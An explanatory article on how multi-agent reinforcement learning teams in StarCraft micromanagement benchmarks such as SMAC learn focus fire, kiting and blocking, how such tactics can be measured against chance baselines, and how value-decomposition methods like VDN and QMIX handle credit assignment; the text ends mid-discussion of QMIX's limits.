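# Emergent team tactics in multi-agent reinforcement learning games: focus fire, kiting and flanking

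## Small battles in strategy games and how teams of agents learn them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. One standard exercise is a small battle from a strategy game, in which a handful of soldiers, each controlled by its own agent, fights a group of enemy soldiers that follow a fixed script. The agents receive a score for damage, kills and victories, and a learning algorithm adjusts their behaviour over many battles to raise it. Teams trained this way often learn tactics that human players have names for. They concentrate their shots on one enemy at a time (focus fire), retreat between shots from an enemy that can only strike at close range (kiting), or attack from clearly different directions at once (flanking). These tactics are called emergent because the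 agents develop them during training and nobody programs them in.

The battles come from real-time strategy games, in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army and tries to destroy the opponent. Players act continuously instead of taking turns. Most of the research uses StarCraft (1998) or its sequel, StarCraft II. Players divide the work into macromanagement, which covers the economy and the choice of army, and micromanagement, or "micro", which is the moment-to-moment control of individual units (soldiers, vehicles or creatures) during a fight.

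Researchers began with battles because the full game of StarCraft was too big to learn. In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate of at least 10^1685 possible states for a typical StarCraft game, compared with about 10^170 for Go, and a peak of about 400 units to command. They judged a learned controller for the whole game out of reach at the time and proposed battles as a first step, starting with five Marines (infantry with rifles) on each side. A human expert can win all of their scenarios every time against the game's built-in opponent, but the scenarios are hard for a learning algorithm because the units must coordinate their actions. Reinforcement learning usually explores by trying random actions, and random orders in a battle mostly scatter the units, which then lose quickly and produce little useful feedback.

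A battle is also short, so the algorithm soon has a result to learn from, whereas an agent in the full game takes thousands of actions before it wins or loses. Human players already practise micromanagement as a separate skill, and *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason for building a benchmark entirely from battles. The benchmark, SMAC, runs on StarCraft II and assigns a separate agent to every allied unit. It became the field's standard benchmark. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a successor with randomised battles, reports that more than 600 works had cited SMAC by 2022.

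### One step of a SMAC battle

In one scenario, five allied Marines fight six enemy Marines. At each step of the battle, each allied Marine's agent gets its own observation, a list of numbers about whatever lies within a distance of nine from that Marine. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), an open-source remake of the benchmark, describes what the list contains. Four numbers record whether the Marine can move north, south, east and west. Each enemy adds five more: whether the Marine can attack it now, its distance, its horizontal and vertical offsets, and its health. Each teammate also adds five, with a "visible" flag in place of the attack flag. The last number is the Marine's own health, which brings the total to 4 + 30 + 20 + 1 = 55. Scenarios with several unit types add entries for the type, and some add entries for shields, an extra layer of protection that regrows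 when a unit goes unharmed for a while.

If a unit is dead or out of sight, all its entries are zero, so an agent cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one. The list also leaves out the Marine's own position and the time until its weapon can fire again. The missing reload time matters for kiting, which depends on stepping back while the weapon reloads. An agent has to keep track of the reload time from memory, and the networks that Samvelyan and colleagues trained carry a memory from one step to the next.

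The agent then picks one action from a fixed list. A living unit can stop, move in one of the four compass directions, or attack enemy number *k*. A dead unit can only take the no-op action, which does nothing. The list has 12 actions when there are six enemies, and ranges from 7 to 70 across the benchmark. Healing units such as the Medivac choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack.

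Units can attack only enemies within a distance of six but can see up to nine, so they usually have to move before they can fire. The limit of six applies to every type of unit, including those that fight hand to hand. Ellis and colleagues explain that a unit ordered to attack a target beyond its real reach walks up to it first. Samvelyan and colleagues also disabled, for allied units but not enemies, the automatic response that makes an idle unit in the ordinary game return fire when attacked. Every allied shot therefore results from an agent's choice.

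All the agents choose their actions at the same time. The example program in the *SMAC* repository from WhiRL, the Oxford research group behind the benchmark, collects one action per agent and passes them all to the environment in a single call. The game then runs for eight internal steps, each a sixteenth of a second of game time, while the units carry out their orders. Each decision therefore covers half a second of game time, or about 0.36 seconds of real time at the faster speed most people play at.

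The call returns a single number, the reward, which all the agents share. By default it adds up the health and shield points that enemies lost during the step, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 if the battle is won. A scaling factor then brings the largest intended total for the battle to 20:

$$r_t = 20 \cdot \frac{d_t + 10\,k_t + 200\,w_t}{H + 10\,m + 200}$$

Here $d_t$ is the damage in step $t$, $k_t$ is the number of kills, and $w_t$ is 1 at the moment of victory and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the total health and shields of the enemy army at the start, and $m$ is the number of enemies. The return, which is the sum of rewards over a battle, can exceed 20 if enemies heal or regrow shields.

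Suppose each of the six enemies has 45 health points and no shields. The formula's denominator is then 270 + 60 + 200 = 530, so damage can bring in about 10.2 of the 20 points, kills 2.3 and victory 7.5. A team that kills five enemies and then dies loses the battle but still collects about 10.4 points, more than half the maximum. Against thirty such enemies, the bonus for winning shrinks to about 2.2 points. This is one reason to report the win rate, the share of battles won, alongside the return. Running out of time counts as a defeat. The formula has no penalty for losing allied units, so their deaths lower the return only because dead units deal no more damage. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a sparser reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they recommend the default for fair comparisons.

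### The model behind the benchmark

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words, a team of agents shares one reward, each agent acts on its own partial view, and the next situation depends only on the present one and on what all the agents do in it. Samvelyan and colleagues write it as

$$G = \langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle .$$

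$S$ is the set of possible states of the world. In SMAC, a state specifies the position, health and reload time of every unit on the map. There are $n$ agents, and at each step agent $a$ chooses an action $u^a$ from the set $U$. Their choices form the joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u^1, \dots, u^n)$. The function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the probability that $\mathbf{u}$ changes state $s$ to $s'$, and $r(s, \mathbf{u})$ is the shared reward. Agent $a$ receives only an observation, given by the function $O(s, a)$, from the set $Z$ and has no access to $s$ itself.

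A single observation may be too little to act on, as the missing reload time shows, so an agent may use its whole history $\tau^a$ of observations and actions. Its policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, is a set of probabilities $\pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$. Training looks for the $n$ policies that together make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i}$$

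The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Samvelyan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward about seventy steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Published results normally give the undiscounted sum of rewards.

The model is hard to solve for two reasons. First, there are many joint actions. A living Marine facing six enemies has at most eleven actions, but five such Marines have up to 11^5 = 161,051 combinations, and 27 Marines facing thirty enemies can have more than 10^41. Second, each agent must act without the information the others have. If the agents shared all their information, the task would be an ordinary decision problem with one very large action set. Because they don't, finding the best policies is NEXP-complete, and every known method for solving such problems takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

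### Training together, acting alone

When agents train in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history, as long as the finished policies don't need them. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative MARL.

In SMAC, each agent must act at test time using only its own history, with no messages and no access to the global state. During training, the agents may share observations, network parameters and gradients (the signals that change the parameters), and the algorithm may use the global state. For five Marines against six, that state is a list of 98 numbers giving the health, reload time and coordinates of each allied Marine, the health and coordinates of each enemy, and the last action of each agent.

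A common way to use the extra information is to train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return. It may estimate a value $V(s)$ for the whole state, or $Q(s, u^1, \dots, u^n)$ for a joint action in that state. The algorithm makes actions more likely when they lead to a better result than the critic estimated, and less likely when they lead to a worse one. The critic can account for an enemy that one Marine cannot see, so its estimates are less noisy than estimates based only on that Marine's observation. After training, the researchers discard the critic and keep only the policies $\pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$.

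Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) covers more than centralized critics. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the idea "quite vague" and includes any method that learns from information the agents will lack afterwards, such as the policies of the other agents. Saying that a team "used CTDE" therefore doesn't specify what extra information the algorithm had during training, only that the agents didn't have it during the battle.

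The centralised part may also contribute less than its popularity suggests. Ellis and colleagues trained two closely related algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO, on their randomised battles. MAPPO's critic uses the global state, while IPPO's uses a single agent's information. The two algorithms had nearly identical win rates across the maps. Each was run only three times per map, so the researchers could have missed a small advantage, but they would have seen a large one.

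In most SMAC teams, the agents also share one network. Samvelyan and colleagues train a single set of parameters and give each unit its own copy, adding the agent's number to its observation so that the copies can behave differently. Execution is still decentralised because each copy uses only its own unit's history. Marines with the same parameters can also make different choices because they have different views of the battle.

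### The scenarios and their names

The 14 scenarios in the final SMAC paper fall into three groups. (An earlier version listed 22, and the repository still has all of them, so published results draw on both lists.)

In a symmetric scenario, both armies have the same units. The scenario 2s3z, for example, gives each side two Stalkers and three Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance, Zealots fight hand to hand, and a Zealot that reaches a Stalker has the advantage. A good team therefore has to keep the enemy's Zealots away from its Stalkers. In an asymmetric scenario, the enemy has extra units, as when five allied Marines fight six enemy Marines. The allied team cannot win by trading damage evenly, and Samvelyan and colleagues stress that its agents have to consider the enemies' health when they choose targets. The designers built each micro-trick scenario around a particular manoeuvre. In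 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers face five Zealots, and the designers say the Stalkers can win only by kiting the Zealots around the map and killing them one after another.

Most names are short descriptions of the armies, though a few are nicknames. The learned team comes before "vs" and the enemy after it, each as a number and a unit code, so 5m_vs_6m is five Marines under learned control against six scripted ones. The code m stands for Marine, s for Stalker, z for Zealot, h for Hydralisk, c for Colossus, zg for Zergling and sc for Spine Crawler. A name without "vs" gives the army that both sides have. The name 3s5z, where each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, is easy to confuse with 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers fight five Zealots.

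| Name | Learned team | Enemy | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | symmetric |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | asymmetric |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | asymmetric |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | kiting (micro-trick) |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | focus fire (micro-trick) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | positioning (micro-trick) |
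| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | blocking a narrow passage (micro-trick) |

The last column lists the tricks the designers expected a winning team to use, but a win doesn't prove that the team used them.

WhiRL's names for SMACv2 scenarios, such as protoss_5_vs_5 and terran_10_vs_11, give one of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), followed by the numbers of allies and enemies. The names cannot list unit types because the program draws those at random before each battle.

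### One controller or many agents

A single agent can control a whole army. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, works this way. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a single policy that receives whatever the player can observe. At each step, it selects a type of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and when to act next, from about 10^26 possible choices. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), confirms that it uses a single neural network for each of the game's three races.

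In the title of the AlphaStar paper, "multi-agent" refers to a league of almost 900 players that competed against one another. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar in this league, where each player commanded a whole army and no two players ever controlled units on the same side.

For a controller of this sort, focus fire is a single decision, such as ordering eight units to attack the same enemy. The controller may choose a bad target, but it doesn't have to coordinate separate decisions by its units. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that centralised control already implies coordination over what each agent does. AlphaStar's focus fire is therefore evidence of skill, but it needs no explanation of how separate units came to choose the same target.

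Focusing fire is a coordination problem when a separate agent controls each unit. If five Marines each picked one of six enemies at random, all five would choose the same target in one of every 1,296 volleys on average. Agreeing on a single target can also waste shots. In the original StarCraft, a Marine has 40 hit points and each shot from another Marine removes 6, so seven shots kill it. If fifteen Marines all fire at the same enemy Marine, eight of the shots are overkill, or damage beyond what the kill needed. It would be better to send seven shots at one enemy, seven at a second and the last at a third. A central controller can assign those targets directly, but fifteen separate agents must each work out which group they belong to at the same moment, without exchanging messages.

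Usunier and colleagues compromise by having units choose one after another. Each unit knows the commands given to earlier units, so the eighth Marine can take into account the seven shots already ordered. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of units. But each unit's choice depends on the full state and the earlier choices, and Usunier and colleagues say they use the multi-agent structure only to organise the set of actions.

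How much coordination SMAC demands depends on how much the agents' observations differ. According to Ellis and colleagues, partial observability matters only if one agent observes something relevant to another agent's choice that the other neither knows nor can infer. They find little of this in SMAC, because units see far and most of the relevant information is available to the whole team. A simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy in range" can then lead five Marines to attack the same target, which would look like teamwork in a replay even though none of them takes the others into account.

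## Defining focus fire, kiting and blocking so that they can be counted

A viewer who expects focus fire will find some in almost any replay. If two Marines each pick one of two enemies at random, they shoot the same one half the time, and a clip of that moment looks coordinated. A claim about a tactic therefore needs a counting rule that a program can apply to every battle log, and a benchmark, which is the count the same rule gives for units with no plan.

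### Four against four

Four units face four enemies. Every unit has 40 health and deals 10 damage per step. All eight fire at the same moment, so a unit still fires in the step when it dies. If each unit on both sides shoots at a different opponent, everyone loses 10 health per step and all eight die at step 4.

Now suppose that one side puts all its shots on one enemy at a time, while the enemies keep shooting at different targets.

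| Step | Enemies that fire | Damage to the focused team | Enemies left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The focused team kills one enemy per step and takes 100 total damage instead of 160. If the ten enemy shots are spread as evenly as possible, two of its units take 30 damage, two take 20, and none die. If each enemy instead kept shooting at the unit opposite it, the last enemy alive would hit the same unit four times and kill it.

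Both teams deal 40 damage per step while all four units live, so focusing does not increase a team's own firepower. The whole gain comes from preventing enemy shots. If both sides focus, neither gains an advantage, and they destroy each other in nine steps instead of four.

### What "emergent" should mean

A workable definition of an emergent tactic requires that nobody programmed the tactic in and that no term in the reward specifically rewards it. A bonus for every pair of allies that hit the same enemy would break the second condition for focus fire. The environment need not be neutral, so the reward and the list of actions can both favour a tactic that nobody mentioned.

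In the battle above, for example, SMAC's reward scaling formula makes 40 damage worth 2 points and each kill worth 0.5. At step 1, a team that focuses its fire earns 2.5 points, and a team that spreads its fire earns 2. By step 4, both have earned the same 10 points for damage and kills, but the focused team got its kill bonuses earlier and is still alive to collect the 10 points for victory.

An earlier reward gives no bonus for kills. Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, start from the difference between the health that the two sides lose in a step:

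$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Delta_j - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

$M$ is the number of enemies, $N$ the number of allies, and $\Delta$ the health a unit loses in that step. The agents learn from a local version of this reward, which covers only the units each agent is currently interacting with. If both sides in the four-against-four battle spread their fire, the reward is zero at every step. For the focused team it is 0, then 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Focusing brings no reward at the first kill, only later as the enemy's fire weakens. Peng and colleagues report that their agents learned "focus fire without overkill" and hit-and-run attacks with no human demonstrations. That claim meets both conditions, although their agents, unlike those in SMAC, can pass information to one another before each action.

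Other rewards target the tactic more directly. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) introduces a game in which two teams of five specialised fighters compete for kills. During training, every agent whose attack lands on an enemy in the step when it dies earns 0.05. Ordinary damage earns 0.001 per health point, and damage beyond the enemy's remaining health earns nothing. The Mage, a long-range fighter, does 13 damage with its basic attack, so it can earn 0.013 by hitting an undamaged enemy or 0.05 by joining a kill that its teammates have already secured. Agents that learn to attack a dying enemy together in this game are following a direct incentive.

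*DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which trains teams of simulated fighter aircraft, is even harder to fit to the definition. It describes two aircraft converging on one opponent as emergent behaviour, but adds that a "target-priority auxiliary task", an extra training objective alongside the main reward, guided them. If that objective concerns which enemy to attack first, then agreement on a target is close to what the designers asked for.

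The list of actions can also make focus fire easier to learn. A SMAC agent attacks by choosing an enemy's number, and enemy 3 is the same unit for every agent. Since the agents usually share one network, a habit such as "attack the lowest-numbered enemy in range" would produce focus fire in any team whose members stand close together. Peng and colleagues' agents instead choose an angle and a distance for each attack, so they have no shared numbering to coordinate on. Neither design disqualifies the result, but a reader needs the full reward and the action list to judge how much the agents had to discover.

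### Counting focus fire

Counting these tactics starts with a record of which unit shot which. A SMAC log contains every agent's chosen action, but a unit ordered to attack may still be walking towards its target or reloading. The global state records each unit's reload time, which jumps when the weapon fires.

Let $A_t$ be the number of allied units that fire at step $t$, and let $n_{j,t}$ be the number of them that fire at enemy $j$. The share of attackers on the most-attacked enemy is

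$$F_t = \frac{\max_j n_{j,t}}{A_t}$$

The average should cover only steps in which at least two allies fire and have at least two enemies to choose from. In the example, the focused team scores 1 at every counted step. Its opponents score 0.25 at step 1, 0.33 at step 2 and 0.5 at step 3. Their behaviour never changes, and their score doubles only because fewer of them are left to fire at different targets.

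The measure therefore needs a benchmark. If four units each choose at random among four enemies, the average value of $F_t$ is 0.53. With two enemies left, it is 0.69. A score of 0.6 is slightly above chance against four enemies but below chance against two. This rise in the chance value also distorts comparisons between wins and losses, since a winning team spends more of the battle facing a few survivors. Subtracting the chance value, calculated at each step from the enemies in reach, corrects for this.

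Hawili and colleagues make this comparison for individual targets. For every attack where the attacker had at least two enemies in reach, they calculate how often a given enemy would be the target if attackers chose evenly. The strongest learned team in their first tournament sent 88% of such attacks at the enemy Rogue, a fast hand-to-hand fighter, compared with 37% expected by chance. A human expert, the game's lead developer, controlled all five fighters and could think for as long as needed before each move. The expert sent 41% at the Rogue, compared with 39% expected by chance, and won all three games, by 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. These games show that a team can concentrate its attacks far more than chance predicts and still lose badly, but three games against one expert are too few to rank ways of choosing targets.

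$F_t$ can also be high when agents are not responding to one another. If enemies arrive in single file, every unit will fire at the first in line. Units will also converge on one target if they all follow a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy in range". Because $F_t$ measures only agreement on a target, testing whether agents take each other into account requires an experiment that changes what one agent sees or does and checks whether the others respond.

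### Counting overkill

Suppose six attackers, each dealing 10 damage, fire at one enemy with 40 health. They score a perfect $F_t$ of 1, but four shots were enough and two were wasted. Let $D_{j,t}$ be the total damage of the shots that hit enemy $j$ at step $t$, and $h_{j,t}$ the health (and shields) it had just before. Wasted damage as a share of the total is

$$W = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \max(0,\; D_{j,t} - h_{j,t})}{\sum_{t}\sum_{j} D_{j,t}}$$

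Here $W$ is 20 out of 60, or one third. If four units had shot the first enemy and the other two a second one, $W$ would be 0 and $F_t$ would fall to 0.67. A team that divides its fire this way kills three such enemies in two steps, while a team that always shoots together needs three. Because the faster tactic has the lower focus score, $F_t$ and $W$ need to be read together.

Some wasted damage is unavoidable. In the original StarCraft, the seven shots that kill a Marine deal 42 damage to 40 health, so even perfect play wastes about 5%. Wraiths, which are flying fighters, can kill each other with no waste, because each hit removes 20 of the target's 120 hit points. Usunier and colleagues warn against overkill most strongly in their battles between Wraiths, where each unit waits 22 frames between shots, at roughly 24 frames per second. A seventh Wraith that joins a volley of six therefore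 wastes almost a second of firing time.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested a script for extreme focus fire, in which the whole team attacks the closest enemy until it dies, then moves to the next closest. The script ignores the limits on what each unit can see. It wins 90% of battles on 2s3z but none on nine of the 14 scenarios, including 5m_vs_6m, MMM2 and 3s_vs_5z. Its focus score would be close to 1 on every scenario by construction.

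### Counting kiting

*Neuroevolution for RTS Micro* (2018), which evolved networks to control ranged units against hand-to-hand enemies, describes kiting as a repeating cycle. A fast unit with a long-range weapon fires, runs out of the slower enemy's reach, turns back, fires again and runs again. The purpose is to deal damage without taking any, so a natural measure is the number of hits taken per shot fired:

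$$K = \frac{\text{enemy hits on the unit}}{\text{shots the unit fired}}$$

Suppose a shooter fires once every three steps, and an enemy next to it strikes once per step. A shooter that stands still takes three hits for every shot it fires, so $K = 3$. A shooter that retreats while reloading, and is caught for one step every two reload cycles, takes one hit for every two shots, so $K = 0.5$.

The benchmark is the same battle with units that hold their position and shoot. Without it, a low $K$ is weak evidence of kiting, because a unit can also avoid hits when a teammate draws all the enemies or when the enemies die before reaching it. Calculating $K$ separately for each unit identifies the decoy, whose own $K$ will be high. A unit that runs away and rarely shoots can also have a low $K$, so $K$ should be reported with the number of shots the unit fired, as a share of those its reload time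 would have allowed.

To record the kiting movement itself, a program can count complete cycles, in which a unit fires, its distance from the nearest enemy grows, and it fires again. One cycle could be an accident. But on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to kite five Zealots, Samvelyan and colleagues say the kiting takes up most of the battle and lasts at least 100 steps, or 50 seconds of game time, so a team that had learned the tactic should repeat the cycle many times in every battle.

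Enemy hits on allied units are harder to log than the allies' own shots. SMAC's global state leaves out the enemies' reload times, so their strikes appear only as drops in allied health and shields. Two strikes within the same half second therefore look like a single larger strike. When all the enemies are of one type, dividing the drop by the damage of a single strike gives an approximate count. StarCraft II's replay files are another source. *HLSMAC* (2025), a benchmark of StarCraft II battles that call for higher-level strategy, uses them to calculate its behavioural measures, including unit survival and damage to important targets.

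### Counting blocking

Units block by standing close together in a narrow place, so that most of the enemy army cannot reach them. Samvelyan and colleagues say that in SMAC's corridor scenario, the six Zealots should wall off the narrow part of the map so that the 24 Zerglings, which fight only at close range, cannot attack from several directions.

The quantity to count is the number of enemies able to strike at once. Let $d_{ij,t}$ be the distance between ally $i$ and enemy $j$ at step $t$, and let $\rho_j$ be that enemy's reach:

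$$B_t = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\min_i d_{ij,t} \le \rho_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers living enemies. *HLSMAC* uses the same kind of distance test to count how often allied units get close to an important target. If a wall lets only eight of the 24 Zerglings reach the Zealots, $B_t$ is 8, and the Zealots take a third of the damage they would take from all 24. Blocking reduces the enemy's shots while every enemy is still alive, whereas focus fire reduces them by killing the shooters.

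$B_t$ also falls as enemies die, so it should be divided by the number still alive. The average should leave out the steps before the armies meet, when $B_t$ is zero for any team. The result can still be low without a wall, for example when Zerglings arrive one at a time or Zealots run away. To count as a block, the allied units must also stand side by side across the passage and stay there while the enemies press against them. If the same team scores about as low on open ground, the passage was not responsible. This test needs only distances, but flanking needs separate measures because it depends on the angles between attackers.

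### Evidence from selected frames

Many papers do not count these tactics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), for example, present a new training algorithm in *QFree* and measure its win rates. They train it 20 times on each SMAC scenario and compare its average win rate with those of five older algorithms. QFree wins 77.8% of battles on MMM2 and 66.3% on 2c_vs_64zg, while the best of the older algorithms wins 70.2% and 52.9%.

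To show the tactics, Wang and colleagues print "representative video frames" from the same two scenarios. They report that the team on MMM2 attacks the enemy's healing unit first, and that on 2c_vs_64zg the two allied Colossi, which are tall walking machines, focus their fire and kite the Zerglings. They don't say in how many battles this happened, or how often the healer would be the target by chance. They also show no frames from the older algorithms, so nothing connects the tactics to the higher win rate. A team trained with one of those algorithms may focus its fire and kite just as much.

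The frames show that the behaviour occurred at least once, which helps in deciding what to measure. Focus fire by Colossi needs a closer definition before it can be counted, because a Colossus's beam burns several enemies in a line. Two Colossi can therefore hit the same enemy without trying to, and most of the damage may fall on enemies that neither selected.

The evidence in *DRG-MAPPO* is weaker because it comes from a single battle of two aircraft against two. Even if two attackers chose at random between two opponents, they would pick the same one half the time.

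In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), four defenders move sideways along the bottom of a ten-lane board and shoot up their own lanes at approaching enemies. The paper's rule for "cooperative focusing" is that at least three defenders occupy the same lane for at least two steps in a row. Trained teams met this rule in 81.4% of episodes, and teams that acted at random met it in 0.548%. Trained teams also survived about four times as long, which gave them more chances, but that alone can't explain the gap, since they met the rule about 330 times as often per episode.

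It is less clear what the difference measures, because the rule counts positions. Three defenders in one lane may be shooting at the same enemy, but they may also be healing themselves, saving energy or passing through. All four defenders share one network, which could make them drift the same way. A rule that required three shots at the same enemy would have been as easy to program and would have fit the name much better.

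### When a good count describes style, not success

A careful measure of focus fire can still be a poor guide to how well a team fights. The most detailed example comes from a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ševčík, 2026), which uses a game quite unlike StarCraft. Ševčík trained teams of two knights and two archers to hold off waves of zombies, tried seven reward functions with five training runs each, and measured success by episode length, meaning how long the team held out.

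Ševčík's thesis measures focus fire as the share of attacking agents that are attacking the same enemy as a teammate at the same time. If four agents split into two pairs, and each pair attacks its own enemy, this score is 1, whereas $F_t$ is 0.5. Cohesion is the share of pairs of living agents that stand within 200 pixels of each other. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with episode length, where +1 would mean that teams with higher scores always lasted longer and −1 the reverse.

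| Measure | All 35 runs | Within the same reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Focus fire | −0.795 | −0.117 |
| Cohesion | −0.445 | −0.011 |
| Knights' survival | +0.827 | +0.895 |

Across all the runs, teams that focused their fire more survived for less time, but this relation nearly disappeared among teams trained with the same reward. The reward function affected both how the agents fought and how long they lasted, so the focus score mainly reflects which reward a team had trained on. Teams rewarded for keeping archers and knights on separate halves of the screen had the highest focus score and lasted 432 steps on average, compared with 701 for teams rewarded for staying alive.

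Part of the explanation may be how the score works. Ševčík warns that high focus fire can come from "everyone reacting to the same crisis". The program also treats any enemy within 400 pixels and inside a 60-degree cone as an archer's target, so a crowded screen can raise the score by itself. Another part is the game itself. Zombies do damage only by touch, so killing one early does not reduce incoming fire as it does in the four-against-four battle. Defenders who each stop a different zombie also cover more of the screen.

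Ševčík then changed one rule so that archers, as well as knights, could break the shields that some zombies carry. Across the original and modified games combined, focus fire correlated with longer survival for two of the reward functions (0.661 and 0.697) and with shorter survival for two others (−0.842 and −0.818). Each correlation comes from at most ten runs, so its exact size means little, but the change of sign shows that a conclusion about focus fire in one game may not hold in another.

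Hawili and colleagues found a similar gap among the nine teams in their tournament, which they ranked by Elo, a rating of strength based on results. The number of steps in which two or more teammates attacked at once, whether or not they chose the same target, had almost no correlation with strength (−0.02). The share of kills in which at least two teammates helped, by attacking or healing in the final step, rose with strength (a correlation of 0.85). But they tested 138 measures on only nine teams, and after they corrected for the number of tests, this second correlation could easily be due to chance.

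## Training a team until the tactics appear

The shared reward makes it hard for a team to learn tactics. After each step of a SMAC battle, every agent receives the same reward, whatever its own unit did. Suppose three enemies are each one shot from death. Marine A shoots the first, Marine B shoots the second, and Marine C steps back for no good reason. Two enemies die, and all three agents receive the reward for two kills. An algorithm that reinforces whatever came before a reward will make C more likely to step back next time. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

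*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes problems both with training agents separately and with training one controller for the whole team. Agents that each learn alone from the team's reward receive "spurious" rewards, earned by teammates they cannot see. A single controller can produce a "lazy agent". In the paper's example, a two-player football team learns from the number of goals it scores. Once one player has become the better scorer, the other player's shots lower the team's results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

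### Adding and mixing individual values

Their remedy, VDN, builds on Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the return it can expect from each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, so that it keeps trying alternatives. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the next situation:

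$$y = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s', u')$$

VDN applies this rule to the team as a whole, but builds the team's estimate from one value per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a=1}^{n} Q_a(\tau^a, u^a)$$

Training compares only the sum of the agents' values with the target. Any error in the sum flows back through the addition into every agent's network. Over many battles, the team kills fewer enemies when C steps back than when C shoots, so C's own value for stepping back falls. The sum is largest when each agent's value is largest, so after training each agent can pick its own highest-valued action without computing the sum, exchanging messages or searching through the joint actions.

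A sum is limited because one agent's choice always adds the same amount, whatever the others do. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a small game in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The first agent chooses which of two payoff tables the pair will play. In one table, every outcome pays 7. In the other, the pair earns 8 if both agents pick action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. In that second table, switching to B adds 1 when the teammate picks A and 7 when the teammate picks B, but a sum can only represent one figure for both cases. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for the outcome that pays 8, so it chose the table that always pays 7.

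Their algorithm, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible function and keeps only the property that lets agents choose separately. The team's value must never fall when one agent's own value rises:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } a$$

A small "mixing" network computes $f_s$. Its weights cannot be negative, which guarantees the condition. Other networks generate those weights from the global state, so the mixture can change as the battle develops. In the small game, QMIX learned the correct value of 8. The researchers discard the mixing network after training, and each agent keeps only its own $Q_a$.

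On the 14 SMAC scenarios, QMIX had the highest average win rate of the algorithms that Rashid and colleagues tested, and it won more than 95% of battles on each of the five easiest. They credit most of its advantage over VDN to its use of the global state and to an extra layer that made training faster, rather than to the flexibility of its mixing network. On the scenarios where they examined the trained network, it had learned something close to a weighted sum at almost every step.

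They also removed the agents' memory in two scenarios. This made little difference on 3s5z, but memory was crucial on 3s_vs_5z, the kiting scenario. That fits with SMAC's observations leaving out reload time. A team meant to kite therefore needs a network with memory, or several recent observations as input.

### When the best shot depends on a teammate's shot

Under QMIX's condition, if enemy 1 ranks above enemy 2 as a target for Marine A, that ranking must hold whatever Marine B does in the same step. This conflicts with avoiding overkill, which requires A to shoot enemy 2 exactly when B shoots enemy 1.

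Suppose enemy 1 has 6 health left and enemy 2 has 2, and either would die from one shot. Before scaling, SMAC's reward is the health removed plus 10 per kill, so the first kill is worth 16 and the second 12. Counting only this step, the four joint actions pay:

| | B shoots enemy 1 | B shoots enemy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A shoots enemy 1** | 16 | 28 |
| **A shoots enemy 2** | 28 | 12 |

Among all the tables that satisfy QMIX's condition, the one with the smallest total squared error is:

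| | B shoots enemy 1 | B shoots enemy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A shoots enemy 1** | 24 | 24 |
| **A shoots enemy 2** | 24 | 12 |

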